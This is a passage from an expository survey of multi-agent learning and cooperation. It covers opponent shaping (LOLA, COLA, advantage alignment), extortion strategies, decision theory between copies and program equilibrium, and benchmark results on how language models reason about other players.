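Suppose q and r are both 0.2. The slope of V₁ with respect to r is −0.24, so a naive agent 1 learns to reciprocate less. The slope of V₂ with respect to q is −0.28, so agent 2 learns to cooperate less, and both head towards defection.

A LOLA agent also accounts for its effect on agent 2's learning. The slope of V₁ with respect to q is 3.72, and raising r increases agent 2's slope at a rate of 3.6. With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 3.72 × 3.6 = 1.34, which outweighs the −0.24, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate more. Once r passes about 0.28, agent 2 gains by cooperating more, and its naive learning leads it to do so. If η were below about 0.018, the extra term would be too small, and the LOLA agent would also learn to reciprocate less.

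Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Each policy consisted of five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. LOLA agents played like tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners.

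They also paired different kinds of learners, including a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. The table gives the row agent's average payoff.

| Row agent ↓ / Column agent → | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises an agent's payoff against all three partners. Against a LOLA agent, switching again from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers the payoff from −1.04 to −1.17.

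These agents could read each other's parameters. In a harder game, two agents moved around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%.

### When both agents look ahead

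Two LOLA agents make the same kind of mistake as two level-k players at the same level. Each expects the other to take a naive step, but both take LOLA steps. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies the consequences in the Tandem game, where two players choose numbers x and y and receive 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)². Each player gains twice its own number, but both lose the square of the total.

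Naive learners stop when their numbers add up to 1, which gives each a payoff of 0 if the numbers are equal. A LOLA agent raises its number further because it expects the other agent to respond by lowering its own. When both are LOLA agents, both raise their numbers and neither lowers its own. If they start with equal numbers, and each assumes a step size of 0.1 and calculates the effect of the step exactly, they settle at a total of 1.31 and a payoff of −0.41 each. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

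The obvious repair doesn't always converge. It has each agent expect a LOLA step, then a step that expects a LOLA step, and so on. If both numbers are 0 and the assumed step size is 1, the naive step is 2, the LOLA step is 6, and the next two orders give 14 and 30. The steps keep growing, so the agents have no final step to agree on.

Willi and colleagues avoid the endless sequence by training neural networks to find a consistent pair of updates, in which each agent's step is correct given the step the other will actually take. Their method finds such pairs even in cases where the sequence diverges. They also prove that consistent updates, too, can drive players away from the stable outcomes of the Tandem game, although earlier researchers had suspected that inconsistency caused the arrogance. A game can have several consistent pairs, so the agents would still have to select the same one.

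In the prisoner's dilemma, the method came close to the highest possible total payoff when the assumed step size was 1. At a step size of 0.03, every algorithm in the comparison, including LOLA, learned mutual defection. This fits the one-parameter example, in which LOLA needs a large enough η to overcome the immediate loss of payoff from reciprocating.

### Shaping over many updates

LOLA accounts for only the other agent's next update and assumes a particular learning rule. A later family of methods, beginning with model-free opponent shaping in 2022, accounts for many updates and learns their effects by trial and error. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe this approach in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. The shaper plays a trial of several episodes against a learner that updates its policy after each one. The shaper updates its own policy only at the end of the trial, to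 raise its total payoff over all the episodes. It can therefore learn that accepting a lower payoff early raises the total, without knowing how the learner updates. But it needs many trials, and the other agent has to learn over several episodes in each one.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can profit from a naive learner through extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, and 7/26 after it alone defected. It never cooperates after mutual defection. With the payoffs used earlier, the long-run averages then satisfy

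extorter's payoff − 1 = 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1),

whatever the opponent does. Anything the opponent gains above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 gives the extorter three times as much.

| Opponent cooperates | Extorter's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner that keeps raising its own payoff ends up always cooperating, while the extorter still defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. But if two such extorters meet, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero. Either could then do better by cooperating more.

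### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues argue that this pressure can lead ordinary learners to cooperate, without any method designed for shaping. An agent that adapts within an episode is already learning, so another agent can shape its learning during the game. The other agent can learn how to do this over many games, through updates to its weights.

In their 100-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against one of the simple strategies described earlier, drawn uniformly at random. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has.

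Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely if its results were better than expected. Their new algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a small neural network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then sets

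π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(βQ(h, a)),

where h is the history so far, p is the network's prediction of the agent's own action, and Q is the average payoff in the simulations that begin with action a. The constant β was 0.01, so each adjustment was slight. After every 20,000 games, they retrained the network from scratch on all the games so far. The network then predicted the improved behaviour, which became the starting point for the next improvement. They repeated this for 30 phases, having first trained the network on 200,000 games between random simple strategies.

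Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other, in experiments with ten random seeds (separate runs with different random choices). To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against simple strategies, which taught it to best-respond within a game.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 a round, and the A2C extorter about 1.25, which is more than mutual cooperation pays.
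3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced this cooperation.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later collapsed into mutual defection.

Each of two changes to the full training setup led to mutual defection with both algorithms. One removed the simple strategies from the mixture of opponents. The other kept the same mixture but revealed at the start of each game which opponent an agent faced. The second change is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism because it removed only the need to identify opponents. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can defect from the start, without first adapting in a way that the other learner could exploit.

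The paper's appendix also analyses where PPI training can settle. An agent's predictions determine its policy, the agents' policies determine the games it sees, and those games determine its next predictions. In a predictive equilibrium, each agent's network is the best available predictor of the games that all the agents' networks produce. Weis and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if agents may randomise over networks, but they can't guarantee one when each agent has a single network. They also prove that there is always a local version, in which no small change to a network's weights would improve its predictions of the current games.

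If the predictions are perfect, the result is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to a model that is correct about what happens but may be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. None of this favours cooperation, since two agents that always defect, each believing that cooperation would earn it nothing, could also satisfy the definition. The case that this training leads to cooperation therefore rests on the experiments.

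### Tests with language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, saw only the last pair of moves. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred in the trial so far. When both copies were naive, they learned to defect and averaged 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection. Over five runs, the shaper led its partner to play in ways the shaper could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In the stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved outcomes for both copies.

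In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained several open models on three games with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised its own reward. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, and two games about dividing items. The models started with cooperative tendencies, but average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in every game. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was too cooperative at low reasoning effort.

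They then used advantage alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's most expensive calculations. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k)A₁(k),

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action costs agent 1 an advantage of 1 and gives agent 2 an advantage of 2, and βγ = 1. If the sum over agent 1's past advantages is 1, the result is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so training makes this generous action more likely. If the sum is −1, the result is −3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to withhold generosity when they haven't, much like tit-for-tat.

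Models trained this way earned higher total payoffs and punished greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a naive agent against it, the naive agent learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it. The finished model needs no special information about its partner, but the training update uses the other agent's advantages, which competing companies would probably not share with each other.

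### Partners that defeat every learner

An agent that succeeds with its training partners may still fail with others. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner. They compare a learner with the best fixed action it could have played from the start, given how the partner would have responded to that action. Ordinary regret ignores this response, which is why it made constant defection against tit-for-tat look good.

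A learner can't be guaranteed to do well with every possible partner if some partners never forgive. Suppose one possible partner rewards only a learner that always plays A, another rewards only one that always plays B, and both punish any departure forever. The learner's first move then rules out success with at least one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners, with whom a learner that commits to a fixed action gets the same long-run average payoff from it, whatever happened earlier in the game.

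Even so, they prove that every learner fails with some forgiving partner. In their game, the learner gets 1 if both players choose the same one of N actions and 0 otherwise. For any learner, they construct a partner with which some fixed action would have earned more, by at least an amount that can be as close as one likes to

½[(N − 2)/N]².

With 10 actions, this is 0.32 a round, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

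The partner exploits the learner's need to stop exploring at some point. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has probably settled, then rewards only the action it was least likely to settle on. If the learner never stops switching, the partner predicts how long the learner will stay with each action and plays at random for slightly longer, so the learner keeps switching just before the partner would have started rewarding it for staying. For learners that might do either, the proof combines the two partners.

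Real learning partners can also take longer to respond as the game goes on. Suppose a partner uses fictitious play in a game where it is rewarded for matching the learner's action. If the learner has played A for 1,000 rounds, it must play B for more than 1,000 rounds before the partner switches. A learner that tests each action for a fixed number of rounds would eventually stop a test before the partner responded.

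The theorem's partners are much stranger than this, because each is built to defeat a particular learner and would often hurt itself if it also wanted to match. For learners that might either settle or keep exploring, the partner may need a strategy that no program can carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest seeking guarantees only for partners whose adaptation is reasonable given their beliefs, such as those at a limited level in a cognitive hierarchy. Their result rules out a universal cooperator, but a learner could still do well with the partners it is likely to meet.

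### From small games to large agents

Some methods that worked in small games don't work at larger scales. LOLA's extra term involves every pairing of one agent's parameters with the other's. Two policies with five parameters each have 25 such pairs, but two models with 2 billion parameters each have 4 × 10¹⁸. LOLA also depends on how a policy is represented. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity with neural networks, and that its updates can differ between two opponents that behave identically.

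Weis and colleagues' approach avoids both problems. They argue that it should scale because large models already learn in context and train on varied data, but their evidence comes from a network with 128 hidden units playing one game. Piche and colleagues' results suggest that these two properties aren't enough, since their language models had both and still became greedy under ordinary training. But those models trained by self-play, which is closer to the experiment in which Weis and colleagues removed the simple strategies. A better test would be to train language models against a mixture of learners and varied fixed strategies, in games that require more than choosing between two actions.

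Shaping also requires the other agent to learn from the interaction. A deployed model with fixed weights can adapt only within its context, so its partner's influence ends with the conversation unless the developer later trains on it. Foerster and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers might periodically train the next policy on data from the whole fleet. Other drivers could then influence what the fleet learns, but each would have very little effect. If a learner meets 1,000 partners equally often, each supplies 0.1% of its experience, whereas in these experiments a single partner often supplied all of it. A partner would have much more influence if many of the others were copies of it and behaved the same way.

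## Treating one's own choice as evidence about others

Two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once, without being able to communicate. Each knows that the other is an exact copy with the same information. If the program contains no randomness, both will make the same choice, so each will get 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. Philosophers call this the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they disagree about what the copies should do.

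Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so the agent should use the same probability p that the other cooperates when evaluating both of its own actions. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would most want to learn it had chosen. If a copy learned that it had cooperated, it could infer that the other had cooperated too and that its own payoff would be 3. If it learned that it had defected, it could infer that the other had also defected and that its payoff would be 1. The copy should therefore cooperate.

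The evidential argument can favor cooperating even when the other agent isn't an exact copy. Suppose the other agent matches this agent's choice with probability q, whichever action this agent takes. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. At q = 0.9, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At q = 0.6, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

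The threshold also depends on what the other agent does when it doesn't match. If it makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3.

### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's programs can cooperate without settling this dispute. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

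A simple example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so two CliqueBots form an equilibrium. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because changing one program changes what the other program reads and therefore what it does.

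CliqueBot defects if the other program's code differs from its own by even one space, so players who both want to cooperate must first agree on the exact text. If each program instead ran the other, they would get stuck in the endless loop that reflective oracles avoid.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a more robust program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Andrew Critch and colleagues introduced in 2022. DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

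Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on finding a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the code alone, so the theorem implies that a proof of mutual cooperation exists. Critch and colleagues showed that the argument still works when the length of proofs is limited, provided the limit is high enough.

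DupocBots can cooperate even if their code differs in ways that don't affect what they do. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so a player facing it can't get a payoff above 3. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so players still have to coordinate on the better outcome. They also need to be sure that the code they read is the code that will run.

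Searching for proofs is usually impractical, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that could read each other's code, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. Cooperation can still be the better choice when readers make some errors. Suppose a reader mistakes cooperators for defectors, and vice versa, with probability e, and copies the move it expects. Its partner expects 3(1 − e) from cooperating and 1 + 4e from defecting, so it should cooperate if e is below 2/7. This means the reader's accuracy must exceed 5/7, the same threshold as before, but here the partner's program affects the reader's choice.

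### Cooperating on a similarity score

Agents may not be able to see each other's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent sees only a number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. A typical policy cooperates if this number is below a threshold and defects if it is above.

This can support cooperation. Suppose each agent picks a threshold between 0 and 1, and the number it sees is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each agent. If both choose 0.6, each cooperates 60% of the time and expects a payoff of 2.44. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.5, the gap becomes 0.1. That agent then cooperates 40% of the time and the other 50%, so its expected payoff falls slightly, to 2.40. In this example, any shared threshold up to 2/3 is stable.

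This reasoning is still causal, because an agent's policy affects the number that the other agent sees. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied a case where an agent's choice cannot affect the number. They told nine language models that their similarity to the other player was a score between 0% and 100%, then had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ten times at each score.

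When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six of those eight always defected at a similarity score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often reasoning that the other player was a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting at higher scores. The ninth model, GPT-4o, mixed its choices at every score.

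Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, and a few assumed it would otherwise do the opposite of what the model did. With the payoffs used here, the score must exceed 1/3 under the first assumption, or 5/7 under the second, for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

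Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium for agents that reason this way. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. This is Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 both agents must play whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff. With the payoffs used here, both always defect when b is at most 1/4 and always cooperate when b is at least 2/3. Between those values, each cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 at b = 0.5.

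### An agent that predicts its own actions

A score supplied from outside reduces similarity to a single number. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe an agent that infers what its own choices reveal about others. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers hypotheses about its environment and treats its own action as a free choice. Their embedded agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, each of which predicts both the agent's actions and its observations, and it updates its beliefs on both. When it considers an action, it predicts what it would observe if it learned that it had taken that action.

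An example from the paper's appendix, adapted here to the prisoner's dilemma, shows the difference. The agent considers two universes equally likely. Each of the two agents cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other. Within each universe, the two choices are independent.

Before it considers any action, the agent expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.5. If it supposes it will cooperate, the probability of the cooperative universe rises to 0.9, and the other agent cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it supposes it will defect, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.18. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 and defecting 5 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.72, so the embedded agent cooperates. An agent that updated only on its observations would keep the other's probability of cooperating at 0.5 and defect, because defecting would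 then be worth 3 and cooperating 1.5.

Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of link functional similarity. For a universe made up of a policy and an environment, they measure it by

log [w(universe) / (w(policy) × w(environment))],

where w is the agent's prior probability. In the example, each universe has probability 1/2, and so do its policy and its environment, so the ratio is 2 and the similarity is one bit. If the similarity is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

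Agents can be similar because they share an origin, as when developers build them on the same model, or because they have found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses also favours similarity, since describing two copies takes about half as much information as describing two different agents of the same complexity. They prove that the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, always links policies to environments, and that the link is arbitrarily strong for some policies and environments. The proof does not establish whether a particular pair of real agents is similar.

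### Finding out that the other is a copy

The paper also shows how two copies could discover that they are copies just by playing. They play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each cares only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and the remaining probability to the other's strategy being an independent draw from a prior over deterministic strategies.

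If the other agent is a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other agent is independent, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever that agent does. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the prior would have produced the moves so far. Two copies need only one such strategy, while two independent agents need two, so identical moves are evidence that the agents are copies. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a copy is

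α / (α + (1 − α)m).

The table uses α = 0.2 and some illustrative values of m.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate forever, because further identical moves never make it less likely that the other agent is a copy. Changing only the prior can make them defect forever instead. If the prior gives a probability of 0.25 or more to strategies that always answer defection with defection, m never falls below 0.25 while both keep defecting, so the probability that the other agent is a copy never rises above one half.

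### What embedded agents converge to

Both results are subjective embedded equilibria, in which an agent's model may be wrong only about actions it never takes. The definition needs care because Bayes's rule is undefined for an action with probability zero. If both agents are certain to cooperate, the rule can't determine what defecting would be evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues start from a model in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, so an agent that defects should expect the other to defect too. They keep this conclusion as ε shrinks to zero, so the agent compares a payoff of 3 from cooperating with 1 from defecting, and cooperates.

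An embedded equilibrium is stricter than a subjective embedded equilibrium because the agents must best-respond to one another's actual policies and share the same assumptions about what an untried action would reveal. For example, they might all assume that two copies always act alike. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

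The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the agents see all actions and know their own payoffs. It has three further conditions:

- Each agent's prior must contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including its own behaviour.
- Its beliefs must give positive probability to every finite history and every action that could follow it.
- It must play an exact best response to those beliefs, counting its own actions as evidence.

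Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that their forecasts may be off by up to ε. If all the agents also have the same beliefs about the universe, their play is close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If the agents' beliefs contain no links between their own policies and other agents' policies, the theorem recovers Kalai and Lehrer's result.

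To show that agents can meet the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor. It forecasts the next symbol in a history by averaging over all programs of a certain kind. These programs can query whether the inductor's own probability for a given next symbol is greater than p, and the answers follow the same rule as a reflective oracle's. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor excludes from its forecasts the probability that is missing because some programs never finish.

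One drawback of the inductor is that all the agents must share it and use the same prior. The paper calls sharing the inductor "precomputed consistency". Each agent can consult the inductor only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can look. If that limit stays fixed, an agent may never learn to play a best response to its own beliefs. The agents approach an approximate subjective equilibrium if they look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time. No real computer can run the inductor, and the proof that it exists does not establish whether it is unique.

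### Whether the evidence should count

Causal decision theorists can accept all of these probabilities and still reject the conclusion. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but holding the needle up won't prevent the storm. Similarly, the copy has either cooperated or defected, and this agent's choice can't change which, but defecting gives the agent a higher payoff in both cases.

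Evidential decision theorists point out that two copies following their theory get 3 each, while two copies following causal decision theory get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that this comparison is unfair, because the evidential agent faced a cooperator and could have earned 5 by defecting. The main disagreement is whether earning 5 was a real option. If exact copies run the same deterministic program on the same information, one never defects while the other cooperates. If the agents are merely similar, this sometimes happens, and the causal argument is stronger.

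Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory. They argue that causal decision theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, while an embedded agent's decision is part of the system it is predicting. Treating the decision as an outside intervention would discard information and could make the agent's predictions worse. This is a strong argument for using one's own actions to predict others, but a weaker one for evidential decision theory as a rule for choosing actions, because a causal theorist can make the same predictions and still compare actions by their effects. They also give the practical reason that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions.

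The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn offered another defence of cooperation in 2003, when he introduced dependency equilibria to show how cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational (Portakal and Windisch, 2024, *Dependency equilibria*). A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the agents' combined actions. Every action that an agent might take must have the highest expected payoff, given what that action implies about what the other agents will do. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) contrasts this with Nash equilibrium, where agents maximise their ordinary expected payoff.

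For example, suppose both agents cooperate with probability 2/7, both defect with probability 3/7, and each agent is the lone defector with probability 1/7. Given that one agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 2/3, so cooperating is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2. Given that one agent defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting is worth 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. Each agent is therefore indifferent between the two actions and expects twice the payoff from mutual defection.

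This distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator drew the actions from it, an agent told to cooperate would gain by defecting, since disobeying wouldn't change the other agent's instruction. Spohn's defence is that the agents' decision processes may be causally linked before either acts, so neither should assume that the other's choice would stay the same if it chose differently.

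An agent can't get much guidance from dependency equilibria alone because there are so many. A typical game has finitely many Nash equilibria, but *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that the equations for dependency equilibria have a high-dimensional set of solutions. With two players and two actions each, the solutions typically form a curve. Spohn warned that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business" (quoted in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, 2022).

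In functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result, given that every copy of the agent runs the same procedure. To answer, it must work out what would happen if a deterministic program returned something it doesn't return, and there is no accepted mathematical account of how to do this. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent uncertain about which program it is running.

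Cooperation between copies doesn't show which decision theory they follow. In another of the paper's examples, an ordinary Bayesian agent gives some probability to a world that copies its moves. It can learn to cooperate with its copy because it wrongly believes that its choice causes the other's. The theories also lead to the same choice in some design decisions. A developer who writes one program for both players determines both choices, so even a causal decision theorist should write a program that cooperates with its copies.

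### When the similarity is mistaken or faked

An agent that cooperates because it overestimates its similarity to a defector gets 0 instead of 1, and the defector gets 5 instead of 1. A defector that can pass as a copy therefore gains 4, which gives it a strong reason to fake similarity.

Repeated play can limit the damage. Suppose the agent from the table meets an opponent that always defects. After three rounds of mutual defection, the agent thinks the opponent is probably a copy and cooperates. The opponent defects again, which a copy would not have done, so the agent rules out a copy and defects from then on. The mistake lowers its total payoff by 1. The agent could not respond to an opponent that matched its moves until the last round and then defected, and it has no chance to learn in a one-shot game.

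The language models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments relied on weak evidence of similarity. The choice of benchmark barely affected cooperation when the researchers computed similarity scores from benchmarks on subjects such as moral dilemmas and science. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. When models compared their own reasoning with another model's, they consistently judged the two very similar. This made cooperation more consistent, but a dishonest agent could exploit it by writing reasoning that looks familiar and then defecting.

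Other mistakes persist, like the false traps described earlier, because the agent never does anything that would reveal them. For example, an agent that always defects might believe that cooperating would be evidence that it lives in a universe full of exploiters. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs, so the concept alone rules out almost nothing in that setting.

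Random exploration can correct some of these beliefs, though Meulemans and colleagues leave its use by embedded agents to future work. Exploration could also mislead copies of an agent about each other. If two copies explore by tossing separate coins, their exploratory moves will match only half the time. A copy that learned only from those rounds would conclude that its choices reveal nothing about the other's, even if the two always match when they choose deliberately.

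## How language models play when they must anticipate others

When a language model plays a game, researchers can record the action it chooses and, often, the reasoning it writes beforehand. To estimate how many steps ahead the model reasoned, they usually compare its action with the action prescribed at each level of level-k reasoning. This works only if each level prescribes a different action.

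In a bargaining game that earlier researchers used to test language models, a player's claim doesn't reliably show how many steps ahead the player reasoned. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) explains why with a simplified version. Two players each claim items from a shared pool, and they get what they claimed only if the pool covers both claims, so the best response is to claim whatever the other player leaves. Suppose the pool holds 10 coins and a level-0 player claims 7. A level-1 player then claims 3, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of 3, claims 7. Someone who sees a claim of 7 can't tell whether the player reasoned two steps ahead or not at all.

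Other games have the same problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects. One move in rock-paper-scissors can separate at most three levels, because the game has only three actions. Longer play gives more evidence. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and models play 40 rounds against an algorithm that reasons at a fixed level.

An action can also reveal nothing about a model's beliefs. In a sample game from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the model gets 9.6 or 7.9 points from action B and 4.2 or 4.4 from action A, depending on what the other player does. B is better either way, so choosing it is consistent with any forecast of the other player's move. For this reason, some researchers study a model's beliefs separately from its choices. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) do this in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*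 because earlier work had mostly measured how closely models followed an equilibrium or how deeply they seemed to reason.

### Games that tell the levels apart

Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which levels 0 to 9 all prescribe different actions.

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | Each player asks for 50 to 70 and receives it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for asking exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, …, 50 |
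| All-pay auction | Each player bids 0 to 10 and pays the bid, win or lose. The higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, …, 10 |
| Nash demand game | Each player demands 1 to 20 and receives it if the demands total 20 or less. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher earns nothing | 20, 19, 18, …, 11, 9 |
| Ring game | Five players in a ring ask for 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for asking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for asking exactly 7 more than the right | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

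In the first three games, a model could find most of the answers without thinking about the other player. In the 11–20 game, for example, once it knew that level 1 asks for 2 less than level 0, it could subtract 2 again for each further level. This shortcut fails in the ring game. Level 3 asks for 11, and subtracting 3 again would give 8, which earns 8 + 10 = 18. Asking for 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, so level 4 asks for 18.

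In results from August 2026, four models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were those of levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves instead. Each model played 20 trials for every combination of game, opponent and condition. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, first with a description and then with past moves. It leaves out level 10 for the ring game, where that level prescribes the same action as level 0.

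| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
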